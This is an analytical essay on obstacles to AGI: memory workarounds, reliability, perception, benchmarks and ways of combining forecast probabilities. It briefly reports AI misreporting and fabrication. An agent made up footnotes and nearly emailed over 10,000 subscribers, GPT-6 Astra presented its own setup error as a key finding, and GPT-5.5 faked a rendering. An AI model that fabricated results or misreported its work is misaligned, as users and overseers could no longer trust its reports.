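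However, keeping knowledge in the context takes a lot of memory. O'Neill and Partridge (2026) point out in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that the stored keys and values grow in proportion to the context and can soon take up more memory than all the model's weights. If the weights occupy 140 gigabytes and each token adds a third of a megabyte, the context outgrows the weights at 420,000 tokens. They conclude that lasting knowledge has to move into the weights, which suits their employer, Baseten, because it sells model training.

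Most of those 20 million tokens aren't worth keeping. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 post, proposes keeping very little. After each task the model writes a few short notes, which stay in its context permanently, and longer documentation, which it stores on disk and opens when needed. Suppose the context holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, it fills the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which would take over the notes and condense them. If the model wrote only 1,000 tokens of notes a day, the space would last 500 days.

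Writing such notes is hard because the model has to guess what information a fresh copy would lack. The post suggests training this skill directly. One copy would do a task and write notes, other copies would use those notes on further tasks, and the reward would depend on how well they all do, with a penalty for length. Most of the later tasks would resemble the original, but about one in ten would be unrelated, so that the model also learns when to ignore its notes. The post contains no experiment, but in a trial by Froger and colleagues, a small model learned to make better use of its own history, which suggests that the idea could work.

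Under the proposal, underlying ability improves only when a new model replaces the old one. The new model will generally be more capable, but its developer hasn't trained it on the customer's private work, so for that it relies on good notes from its predecessor. One commenter on the post recommends publishing the notes so that later models can train on them, but few firms could do that.

### What notes leave out

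The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered Patel's essay point by point. He argued that if a few rewritten paragraphs teach a model Patel's style, Patel can save a set of them and load it at the start of every session. Patel had also complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes undid an improvement because a summary had left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested putting the reason in a code comment, as programmers do for one another. He also said that firms spend months or years training employees but put far less effort into setting up an AI tool. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, he thinks models would have a "transformational impact" even if they stayed at about their current level without continual learning.

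Saving paragraphs is a good answer to the problem of losing what the model learned when a session ends, because Patel's own experience shows that examples in the context work. On the saxophone, Mowshowitz replies that he could, with enough attempts, write a program for a robot that plays the instrument almost perfectly. That is a fair workaround, but it differs from notes because it puts the skill in software instead of text.

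Every student in Patel's story is also a beginner. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he makes the line of students infinitely long and still insists that none will play well at the first attempt. He is right about beginners, but notes work well for a reader who has the skill and lacks the local facts. A professional saxophonist who joins a band for one night can do a lot with a note saying that the second chorus goes slower. We can't tell from Patel's story how much of an employee's first six months is spent acquiring new skills and how much is spent learning where things are and what the boss likes.

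The same disagreement arises over chess in the comments on *Prosaic Continual Learning*. One commenter accepts that a model can learn the rules from its context, but doubts that it could match the best players using the same amount of data they need. The reply is that the model could write down its mistakes and the reasons for them, so that the next copy plays better. Both could be right, since steady improvement may still stop well short of mastery. A model could also write a chess program to choose the moves. It could check whether the program was improving by counting wins, but the timing of a joke is harder to score.

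Another commenter objects that experts have absorbed their field so thoroughly that they know what to do without consulting notes, and that notes take up room a person needs for thinking. The reply is that people depend on long-term memory because they can hold only about ten things in mind, whereas a model can hold a million tokens.

That helps with notes in the context but not with documentation on disk, which the model has to open unprompted. Suppose an editor once ruined a guest's story by cutting the pause before its ending. Years later, when a physicist tells a rambling anecdote, the editor may remember the mistake and leave the pause in. An agent might have recorded the same lesson in a file about a historian's episode but have no reason to look there. Finding it would require the same cross-task association, which a larger disk doesn't provide.

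### Training one skill at a time

Developers can also train skills into a model's weights before release. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that by doing this, developers concede that models are weak at learning on the job. AI companies were paying for practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel, whereas people don't need to rehearse every program they might ever use. Patel says this "pre-baking" is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and if they won't, AGI isn't imminent.

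Patel describes a dinner where a biologist talked about deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that the biologist's lab prepares its slides in its own way and will have another small task tomorrow, so building a training process for each task would take more work than it saved.

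Patel considers the reply that it's cheaper to teach a common skill once than to have every copy learn it separately. He accepts this for browsers but says that most jobs need many skills specific to one company. He also argues that either this training is pointless or AGI is distant, but a company might train its models on Excel because customers will pay for that this year, even if it expects them to learn such skills for themselves in three years. Spending on such training is good evidence that the models of 2025 learned poorly on the job but weak evidence about how long that will last.

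Greenblatt thinks AI learning differs from human learning only in degree. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples for each adjustment, but he expects them to improve at both.

A model can also be specialised in layers. A commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning* imagines a company fine-tuning a model for law, then for each country's law, then for a large firm and perhaps its departments. Each layer leaves less to learn from notes, but narrower layers have less training data and fewer users to share the cost. A computer runs a model efficiently only when it processes many requests at once with the same weights. Dwarkesh Podcast puts the best number of simultaneous requests for one large model at over 2,400, and estimates that a single user with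 a private set of weights could get less than a hundredth of the normal efficiency. Small add-on modules avoid most of this loss because everyone still shares the main weights. Transformer compares them to sticky notes in a cookbook, which suit small changes to what a model knows but would hardly teach it a new subject.

Another approach is to update the shared model more often. Charlie O'Neill of Baseten told Patel that the company behind the coding tool Cursor tests a new version of its model every five hours and releases it if it has improved. Doing this for a single firm is harder, according to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a report on the conversation. O'Neill said that catastrophic forgetting sets in after hundreds of small updates that train a model on examples. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it does less damage but also adds little new knowledge. He and the other two researchers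 in the discussion expect the gap between releases to shrink from three months to a week, a day and eventually an hour, at which point they would call continual learning solved.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* makes the same observation about its own proposal, which becomes continual learning as the gap between models approaches zero. The difference between the workaround and continual learning is therefore partly one of speed. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that learning in the weights may be closer than people assume, in which case firms might need notes as a substitute for only a few years. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, is more doubtful. He told Transformer that Google's Nested Learning was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less", and that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data and work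 out what problem it was solving.

### A procedure for judging a workaround

The first step is to name the job the workaround has to do, in terms that can be checked. "Remembers our preferences" is too vague. A better version is that an agent that starts in January should, by June, need no more corrections per episode than a person who started on the same day. The standard shouldn't be perfect memory, because employees also forget things, and some leave and take what they learned with them.

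The next step is to work out the cost per job, including rereading. If an agent keeps 500,000 tokens of notes and history in its context, calls the model 100 times for each job and pays $1 per million tokens, the notes add $50 to every job. If the provider stores the processed notes and charges a tenth of the price to reuse them, they add $5. Using private weights instead also costs money, both to train and to run them, and the owner may have to train them again when a better model comes out.

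Speed covers both how long the agent takes and how soon a correction takes effect. Notes do well on how soon a correction takes effect. If the boss says she hates jump cuts, a note can work within minutes, while the weights can't change until the next round of training, which may need many examples.

The more often a system rewrites what it has saved, the more detail it can lose. Patel described Claude Code as summarizing its session about every 30 minutes, or 16 times in an eight-hour day. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a particular detail, that detail has a 44% chance of surviving the day. If the original files stay on disk, the agent can recover lost details by rereading them.

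A final test would compare the system with a copy that has no notes, as in the tests of continual learning, but over months, because notes have little time to go out of date or contradict one another in a single week. A customer who only wants good work should allow new models during the trial, but someone who wants to know whether notes can replace learning should keep the same model throughout, since any improvement might otherwise come entirely from the upgrade.

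### The video editor

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (November 2026) said of GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." He gave GPT-6 as an example of a system that is still narrow, and the remark doesn't establish that memory is what it lacks. By the standard in his June 2025 essay, an AI video editor should, after six months, understand his preferences, channel and audience as well, and as usefully, as a human editor would.

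Amodei has described how a model might replace six months of experience with a few days of research. It would control a computer, study Patel's earlier interviews and the history of edits, read what people said about them online, and question him and his staff. This can work only if the record contains what the editors learned, and an edit history shows what somebody cut but often not why.

Different parts of the job need different workarounds:

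| What the editor must learn | Workaround | How well it should work |
|---|---|---|
| House rules, such as title style and where advertisements go | Short notes | Well |
| Preferences that Patel can state | Notes with examples | Well, if someone keeps them current |
| Which clips the audience likes | Past clips with viewing figures | Partly, because luck also affects the figures |
| When a pause or an expression is worth keeping | Pairs of rough and finished cuts | Disputed |
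| Operating the editing software | Training before release | Not a memory problem |

Detail is a particular problem with video. A three-hour interview at 150 words a minute is 27,000 words, or about 36,000 tokens of transcript. If the model sees one frame a second and each frame takes 250 tokens, the frames add 2.7 million. A million-token context could therefore hold the transcripts of more than 20 such interviews, but not all the frames from one. The transcripts leave out faces, and also pauses unless somebody marks the timing. An agent could open the video at the moments it thinks matter, but it would first have to identify them.

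The size of the notes and the speed of using them look manageable here. An agent with 500,000 tokens to spare could add 4,000 tokens of notes on each of 125 working days, which is plenty for remarks about individual cuts. It could also apply Patel's corrections to the next cut on the same day.

So far, workarounds seem to have partly succeeded. In June 2025 Patel gave models five out of ten for his text tasks, and by February 2026 he gave them perhaps seven for picking clips. These are one man's casual ratings, but they rose without any continual learning in the weights. According to a sponsor's message in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), his team now uses an AI agent as a producer. When the human editor posts a rough cut, the agent opens the transcript and matches Patel's notes to the right moments, working partly from a file. The message's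 praise counts for little because it is an advertisement, but even there a human editor makes the rough cut.

Patel and Amodei disagree about what is still holding models back. In February Amodei pointed to computer use. Models' scores on one test of it had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in little over a year, but he thought they still weren't reliable enough. Patel replied that he couldn't hand over even his text tasks, which don't depend on computer use, because he had no ongoing way to help the model improve. Amodei guessed that in one to three years an AI would match an editor with six months' experience. In 2025, Patel's estimate had been even odds by 2032.

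Patel could test this by giving one agent a saved collection of notes and past cuts, having an identical agent start fresh on each episode, and hiring a new human editor on the same day. He would then rate cuts from the first and sixth months without knowing who made them. If the agent with notes improved as much as the person, the workaround would have succeeded. If it followed every note and still kept the wrong pauses, he would need to find out whether it couldn't see the difference or couldn't learn it. Showing it 20 pairs of good and bad pauses in a single session would help him tell which, because the agent wouldn't have to retain anything between sessions.

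### Which jobs the workarounds cover

Workarounds should be enough for a job when the model already has the general skill, the local knowledge is or could be written down, and mistakes show up quickly. Maintaining software meets all three conditions, as does much bookkeeping and customer support, where the newcomer mostly has to learn the firm's systems and exceptions. A model with frozen weights may still do these jobs badly, but changing its weights isn't the obvious remedy.

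A workaround may or may not be enough in the macrophage case. The biologist would probably train an assistant by showing them some labelled slides, and a laboratory could put the same slides in a model's context without building a training process. This would work if the model can already see well enough to use the slides. If it has to learn a new way of seeing, the slides may not be enough, and the model is more like the beginner with the saxophone.

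People still disagree about whether workarounds are enough for work that requires a new and deep skill, especially when nobody can write the skill down or score it. Physical crafts are one example, and editorial taste may be another. Research is a harder case, because a long project can develop its own theory, and the people on it become fluent in ideas that no earlier training covered. A model could look up each definition and still think in the old terms. Greenblatt nevertheless expects AI systems to fully automate AI research before they can learn on the job from as few examples as the best people. They could make up for slow learning with more computing power, more practice problems and lessons that one copy learns and shares with the others. Patel has moved in that direction too and now expects superintelligence by 2030, though he still employs a video editor.

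## Ranking the obstacles by difficulty and progress

Patel thinks AI can't edit his videos because it doesn't learn on the job, while Amodei puts more blame on unreliable computer use. At least five other obstacles could be harder to overcome than memory: unreliability, weak visual and physical understanding, poor long-range planning, low data efficiency (needing too many examples to learn), and poor judgement in open-ended work. If any of these takes longer to overcome, solving memory won't be enough to produce AGI.

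### Epoch AI's own jobs

Some of the best evidence on judgement comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tests models on its employees' work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how the institute's researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three tasks to agents in February 2026. He asked them to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 parameters, write an article from supplied data, and move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites.

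The agents failed at all three. The rebuilt website ran, but many of its economic predictions were far from the original's. After about 40 comments, the article still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start again. The last task, which takes a person about two hours of tedious work, went worst. One agent struggled to copy the text. Another copied it but made up the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the post to more than 10,000 subscribers.

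Epoch then expanded this into a regular test, in which graders check a model's work against the requirements that an employee's work must meet. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of these requirements on average in October. They stress that the models still failed, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The result also doesn't mean that the models are 65% of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier requirements. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that require judgement.

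In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of many benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, by Epoch's David Owen (2026), says early evidence suggests the answer is "No".

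"None on any task" understates what models can do. Epoch had already dropped chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If testers keep removing tasks that models have mastered, models will always fail the remaining tasks, even while AI takes over the job piece by piece.

Not all the failures involve memory. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models. This all happened within a single task, so GPT-6 Astra needed better judgement more than a longer memory.

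Another failure is harder to classify. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its graphic style, but the model still produced a cluttered chart where an Epoch designer made a simple one. The designer may have learned on the job what Epoch wants, or may be better at design. Experience may matter, since Hong found that two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Epoch could find out by giving the same instructions and examples to skilled outsiders on their first day. If the outsiders met the standard, a lack of experience at Epoch couldn't explain why the models didn't.

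### Reliability and long projects

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in 2023 that if the economic value of language models turned out to be disappointing, he would blame their unreliability. A customer who has to double-check every answer saves little time.

Reliability is closely tied to the length of a job. Suppose an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, and let *h* be the length of job it completes half the time. Its chance of completing a job of length *t* is then

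chance of success = ½^(t/h)

For a 99% chance of success, *t* can be only about 0.0145 × *h*. An agent that completes eight-hour jobs half the time would reach 99% only on jobs of about seven minutes. Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, so the risk isn't constant, but the calculation shows why an agent can do impressive work and still be hard to trust. It also suggests that reliability and long-range work are largely the same obstacle, since doubling *h* doubles the length of job the agent can do at every level of reliability.

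AI models perform poorly on long projects. The testing company Artificial Analysis gave models 91 tasks from projects that would last several weeks, with the information scattered across thousands of messages, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half the criteria.

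Requiring a model to meet every criterion makes the score very sensitive, though. If a task has 20 independent criteria and a model meets each one 85% of the time, it will meet all 20 on about 4% of tasks. At 95%, that rises to about 36%. A score near zero can therefore rise suddenly after a modest improvement on each criterion.

*Agents' Last Exam*, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, has more than 1,500 tasks from 55 occupations. The College Fix, a news site, reports that every agent tested, including Fable 5, scored 0% on the hardest tier. Several stronger models have appeared since.

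Progress on freelance work has been fast. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that agents complete to a professional standard, and according to The Decoder it rose from 2.5% to 16% in eight months. The later agents had more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of computing time per project, and a second agent that criticised their work like a demanding client. If the earlier agents had less help, part of the rise comes from the setup. Graders also need to check the work carefully, because GPT-5.5 faked one of its renderings, and detecting this required opening the 3D model.

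### Seeing, and learning from few examples

Models do far worse on some tasks when they have to look at a scene instead of reading a description of it. Researchers at Stanford let agents explore a space, secretly moved objects, and had the agents explore again and update their mental map. GPT-5.2 identified the objects' orientation 97.9% of the time in the text version and 14.3% in the visual one, while Gemini 3 Pro did so 98.7% and 23.9% of the time. The gap suggests that these models could handle the logic but couldn't reliably see what was there. They also tended to stick to the old positions despite new observations, so the test involves some updating of memory too.

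Models have similar trouble with visual computer use. In February, Epoch AI estimated that the tasks models could complete half the time were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for the mainly text-based work behind the usual figures. A model that could handle five-hour tasks in text might therefore manage only three to seven and a half minutes on a screen. Both lengths were doubling about twice a year, so computer use was roughly three years behind.

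Critics who argue that AI needs too much data to learn often start with AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 system for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated 971,000 human games, which is more than 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. It then played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. Language models also train on far more words than a person hears. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day will hear about 150 million by the age of 20, while developers train large models on trillions.

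After training, however, a model can learn some things quickly, as GPT-6 Astra did with ARC-AGI-3's small games. The weakness matters most for skills that are missing from the training data and too hard to learn from the context. For those skills, it overlaps with continual learning, because an AI video editor that could change its weights but needed 1,000 examples of each correction would be no use to Patel.

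### Khoja and Hiscott's method

Khoja and Hiscott rank the obstacles by working through the points that GPT-5 lost in the AGI score, which adds up ten equally weighted abilities. They set aside abilities in which models already match people, such as mathematics. For each of the others, they look for a test that shows how far models are from human level and how fast they are improving. Finally, they judge what kind of advance would close the gap:

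- business-as-usual research and engineering, which makes steady improvements
- a "standard breakthrough", on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024
- a "paradigm shift", on the scale of pretrained transformers.

| Ability | Points GPT-5 lost | Evidence in 2025 | Advance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory storage | 10 | Frozen weights, no lasting learning | Standard breakthrough |
| Speed | 7 | Fast with text, slow at some computer use | Ordinary |
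| Visual processing | 6 | From 43.8% to 70.8% on spatial reasoning (people: 88.9%) | Ordinary |
| Working memory | 6 | From 38.8% to 59.7% on spatial memory | Ordinary |
| Memory retrieval | 6 | Invented answers to over 30% of questions | Ordinary |
| Auditory processing | 4 | A start-up's voice models beat the big companies' | Ordinary |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | Visual puzzles 15–40 points easier as text | Ordinary |

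The remaining lost point is for general knowledge. The two scores that rose did so between GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025). On spatial reasoning, models closed 60% of the gap to human level in those 15 months.

In the last column, Khoja and Hiscott in effect judge difficulty by whether known methods have started to close a gap, which is sensible. Recent gains don't explain their ratings. GPT-5 in 2025 scored the same as GPT-4 in 2023 on memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, yet they think only storage needs a breakthrough. They treat retrieval and speed differently because methods that work already exist. For example, Anthropic's Claude models invented answers far less often than GPT-5, and AI companies make models faster every year.

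By that standard, Khoja and Hiscott seem too optimistic about physical understanding. In IntPhys 2, a test from Meta, the task is to judge whether the events in a video are physically possible. People get nearly everything right, but in 2025 the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott mention that researchers such as Yann LeCun think physical understanding may take more fundamental advances. They expect general progress to raise the scores, but they give no example of a method that had done so.

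Khoja and Hiscott may also be too pessimistic about memory. They argue that models use long contexts to give a false impression of long-term memory and that this approach isn't practical over weeks or months. They suggest lasting changes to the weights as a possible solution. But the board-game tests showed that models got better at learning from saved notes in 2026. That progress came through the kind of steady improvement that Khoja and Hiscott call business as usual. Their classification is more convincing for learning without notes.

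A more basic limitation is that the list of ten abilities leaves out several rival obstacles, so they can't rank first. It doesn't include long-range planning, data efficiency or judgement in open-ended work, and it covers reliability mainly as not inventing facts. A model could get full marks on all ten and still mistake a result of its own faulty setup for a discovery.

### Two indicators in 2026

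The spatial memory figures come from MindCube, a test in which a model sees a few views of a scene and has to work out what is hidden or how things would look after a movement. Epoch AI, which now tracks the results, reports that people get about 95% on a subset of the questions. If that figure holds for the whole test, GPT-5 closed 37% of the gap between GPT-4o and people. A year later, Epoch still puts the leading models far below 95%, so ordinary engineering seems to be working, but more slowly than Khoja and Hiscott's article suggests.

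Speed has clearly improved. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in simulations at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Dividing the time by the success rate gives 55 minutes of work per success for Astra and 114 for Sol. A newer model of the same general kind therefore halved the time per success, as we'd expect if speed needs only ordinary engineering. The figures don't include a human time, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap with humans is left.

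### When the score rises but the ability doesn't

Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MindCube*, raised a model's accuracy on their test from 37.8% to 57.8% by training it to map the scene before reasoning from the map. Adding reinforcement learning raised it to 61.3%. This supports Khoja and Hiscott, because known methods improved the score. But training aimed at one kind of question may not help a model find its way around a real kitchen, so a similar rise in a commercial model could indicate less progress than it seems to.

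A model can also give right answers for the wrong reasons. In *QuantiPhy*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked models for physical quantities in more than 3,300 combinations of video and text. The models relied more on remembered knowledge than on the video. Such a model might give the usual speed of a car without measuring the car on the screen, and its answer would be roughly right unless the car was moving at an unusual speed.

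*Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* tested V-JEPA, a Meta model that learns by predicting missing parts of videos. Researchers had credited it with some physical understanding because its prediction errors were larger for impossible events. The new test mirrored videos, turned them upside down and played them backwards. A mirrored video is still plausible, since a ball can roll left as easily as right, but an upside-down video can show a ball falling upwards. On one set of videos, V-JEPA's errors reflected this difference. On another, they rose for the mirror images but not for the videos that were upside down or ran backwards.

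Better tests can make such shortcuts harder to use. Meta's *Leaderboard* includes a test with pairs of almost identical videos that have opposite answers to the same question. A model that judges by the general look of a scene tends to give the same answer to both and get one wrong.

Even a realistic test can cover the wrong part of a job. GPT-5.2 reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's expensive collection of tasks from many occupations, yet the economic effects of AI remained small. Epoch AI's explanation, in a February article, is that testers need tasks they can grade quickly and often, so they choose neat tasks with clear limits, whereas much real work is messy. Scores can therefore improve fastest on the parts of a job that were never the main obstacle.

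### Six problems and no progress

These weaknesses lead some sceptics to reject ranking by benchmarks altogether. One sceptical case for distant AGI lists six unsolved research problems:

1. Hierarchical planning, or breaking a task into smaller tasks that themselves have parts. Making a sandwich includes getting bread, which includes walking to the kitchen without treading on the cat.
2. Continual learning.
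3. Learning from video, which has no neat units like words to predict.
4. Data efficiency.
5. Generalisation, or coping with things that the training data hardly covers.
6. Reliability.

According to this argument, language models have made no progress on any of the six. Solving each one takes basic science, which nobody can schedule, and question-and-answer tests don't measure progress on them. It is better to follow progress by reading and judging the research, because putting a number on a vague idea too early produces a crude substitute for what matters. Khoja and Hiscott's list includes only some of these problems, partly because they started from tests of human ability, while the sceptics started from research fields.

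The sceptics are right about question-and-answer tests, and the V-JEPA result shows how a number can mislead. But to claim "no progress", they need some way to tell whether anything has changed, even if it isn't a number. They offer one for generalisation when they point out that MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned 57 Atari games, couldn't play a 58th. By November 2026, a leading model had gone through all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games. Even allowing for practice on similar games, the ability to learn new ones is progress on the sceptics' own example.

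Progress on other problems on the list also depends on how they are defined. If planning means completing freelance projects, it improved sixfold in eight months. If reliability means making a basic chart that Epoch can use, the best models are reliable most of the time. If it means being right 99.999% of the time, as some jobs require, they may have a very long way to go. All six problems are unsolved by a strict enough standard, but that is compatible with rapid progress.

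A sceptic who says that none of these measures captures the real problem may be right, but would need to say what observation would count as progress. Otherwise, no result could count against the claim, and it couldn't help anyone decide whether planning is harder than continual learning.

### Hassabis's list

Hassabis's list is also based on judgement. In a January 2025 interview, he named reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory as missing. He complained that systems were very strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others, and wanted AGI to perform consistently across all mental tasks. He wanted AI to invent hypotheses as well as prove existing ones, and asked whether a system could invent Go rather than just play it, or arrive at relativity with the information Einstein had.

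Memory and planning were still on his list a year later. AI has proved famous conjectures since 2025, so his complaint about reasoning no longer holds up well. His complaint about inventing hypotheses holds up better, because people posed the questions that the proofs answered. He doesn't measure or rank the difficulty of these obstacles. He does require consistency, which no single breakthrough achieves, because the weakest area sets the limit and may change from year to year.

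Often nobody notices an obstacle until the previous one has gone. Epoch AI gives an example from its podcast interviews, for which its staff write questions in advance. If a model learned to write better ones, the hard part of the job would become understanding the answers and thinking of good follow-up questions on the spot.

### Asking the specialists

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, proposed a way to estimate AI progress without benchmarks. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he describes asking people with 20 years' experience in a subfield what fraction of the distance to human ability the subfield had covered in that time, and whether progress had sped up. They had to judge the subfield as people conceived it 20 years earlier, because otherwise they might count only the areas that later turned out well.

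If a subfield covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same speed, the time left is

20 ÷ f − 20 years

Between 2012 and 2017, Robin Hanson asked AI experts how far their subfields had advanced toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists their answers. Specialists in constraint satisfaction, which covers problems such as timetabling, said computers had passed human level 20 years before. Claire Cardie gave 20% for natural language processing, Murray Shanahan gave 10% for knowledge representation, and Melanie Mitchell gave 5% for analogical reasoning, the subfield closest to cross-task association. If progress continued at the same rate, knowledge representation would reach human level in another 180 years and analogical reasoning in another 380. Experts gave less than 1% for robotic grasping and less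 than 0.5% for explanations that people can understand.

This ranking is useful because specialists know which problems a demonstration avoids, and because the question covers the whole distance to human ability, not only the part that a test measures. It also puts physical skill near the bottom, which fits the weak results on vision and physics.

The extrapolation is much worse. In the early 2020s, a critic of Hanson's method gave an OpenAI model ten random puzzles of the type Mitchell had worked on, such as "if *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become?", and it got nine right. Analogy involves more than letter puzzles, but that result is hard to reconcile with progress of 5% every 20 years. The formula also ignores acceleration, even though Henry Kautz had told Hanson in 2016 that language was 10% of the way there and that progress had noticeably accelerated in the previous five years.

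The answers also depend on who is asked. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) applied the formula to about 15 answers from Hanson's survey and got a median of 372 years. The median was 36 years for 107 answers from a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Among those researchers, it was 142 years for people with at least 20 years in their subfield and 24 years for people with less than ten. AI Impacts suggests that newer researchers had mostly seen the recent, faster years, or that they overrated the progress made in their own period.

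Another problem is that estimates of the total work change. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that each success teaches researchers more about what human-level AI involves, so the estimated total grows almost as fast as they make progress. Suppose a specialist thinks a problem has ten parts and researchers solve two, or 20%. If they solve four more but discover that the problem has 60 parts, the figure drops to 10%, even though they have solved three times as many parts.

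### How the criterion changes the ranking

Different obstacles can rank first depending on whether we judge them by the size of the gap, the speed of progress, the kind of advance needed, or how much closing one gap would narrow the others.

Perception ranks much higher as an obstacle if we count the other abilities that depend on it. Khoja and Hiscott attribute most of the points GPT-5 lost in reasoning to difficulty seeing the puzzles. Its working memory fell short with images and sound, not text, and it was slower on tasks that needed perception or tools. GPT-5 lost 3 points in reasoning, 6 in working memory, 7 in speed and 6 in visual processing, a total of 22 and more than half of the 43 it lost overall. Some of the 22 come from hearing and tool use, so the total is an upper limit on the points lost to poor vision.

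| Criterion | Hardest obstacle | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Size of gap in the AGI score | Memory storage | 10 of 43 lost points |
| The same, counting dependence | Perception | Up to 22 of 43 lost points |
| Size of gap in long projects | Reliability and planning | Every criterion met on 3% of tasks |
| Speed of progress | Memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, tied | No change in score from 2023 to 2025 |
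| Kind of advance | Continual learning | The only gap said to need a breakthrough |

Memory ranks high among the obstacles in this table mostly because the AGI score excludes saved notes. If notes counted, memory storage would score above zero, and the claim that it needs a breakthrough would be weaker. Changing the scoring this way would not help perception or reliability.

Memory can also matter more because other abilities depend on it. An agent that remembered its earlier mistakes would probably be more reliable, and one that learned an organisation's taste might show better judgement. But an agent has to recognise a mistake before it can learn from it, so for some work judgement has to improve first. GPT-6 Astra, for example, treated its failed runs as a finding, and a better memory might only have preserved the wrong lesson.

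The most useful criterion for ranking the obstacles depends on the decision. A laboratory choosing research projects should care most about the kind of advance each obstacle requires, since ordinary engineering will go ahead anyway. An employer deciding whether to give an agent a month-long project should look at failures on whole projects, and whether memory causes them hardly matters.

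## Turning the ranking into a forecast

Turning a ranking of obstacles into a forecast for AGI requires estimating the chance that researchers will overcome every necessary obstacle by a certain year. A mistake in combining the separate chances for each obstacle can change that estimate several-fold.

### Combining the chances

Suppose AGI needs better memory, perception and reliability, and researchers have a 70% chance of solving each by the end of 2030. Their chance of solving all three could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

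| How the three are linked | Calculation | Chance of solving all three |
|---|---|---|
| No two failures ever coincide | 1 − (3 × 0.3) | 10% |
| Independent | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 34% |
| Partly linked by a shared cause | ½ × 0.95³ + ½ × 0.45³ | 47% |
| Solved together or not at all | 0.7 | 70% |

The 10% figure could apply if the problems competed for the same staff, so that solving two usually meant neglecting the third. The 47% figure assumes an even chance that AI research speeds up sharply. Each problem then has a 95% chance of being solved with the speed-up and a 45% chance without it, which still averages 70%. The real figure is probably between 34% and 70%, because more computing power and better training methods help with all three.

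An obstacle may also turn out not to matter. Say it has a 60% chance of being necessary, and researchers have a 50% chance of solving it in time. AGI gets past it if it isn't necessary (40%), or if it is necessary and researchers solve it (60% × 50% = 30%). So the obstacle multiplies the rest of the forecast by 0.7, and anyone who multiplies by 0.5 has assumed that it is certainly necessary. With *n* for the chance that it is necessary and *s* for the chance of a solution,

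multiplier = (1 − n) + n × s

Strictly, *s* is the chance of solving the obstacle if it matters, which may be lower than the overall chance of solving it. If continual learning proves necessary because no simple trick can replace it, it is probably also hard to achieve. With *s* at 30%, the multiplier falls to 0.58.

### Where the calculations go wrong

A forecaster might list memory, learning on the job and month-long projects as three obstacles, give each a 70% chance of being overcome, and multiply to get 34%. But if agents fail at long projects only because they forget what they learned, and learning on the job is the same problem, the three are one obstacle and the answer is 70%. Forecasters can also double count when they extend a trend. AI systems had poor memories throughout the years that produced today's trends, so someone who extends a trend and then lowers the forecast because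 of poor memory has counted it twice, unless memory will matter more in future than it did before.

Treating linked obstacles as independent can make their joint chance of being solved look too low. For example, many of the points GPT-5 lost in reasoning, working memory and speed seem to come from trouble with images and sound. If perception and these three abilities each had an independent 70% chance of being mastered, the chance of mastering all four would be 24%. If perception has a 70% chance, and mastering it gives each of the other three a 95% chance, the joint chance is 60%.

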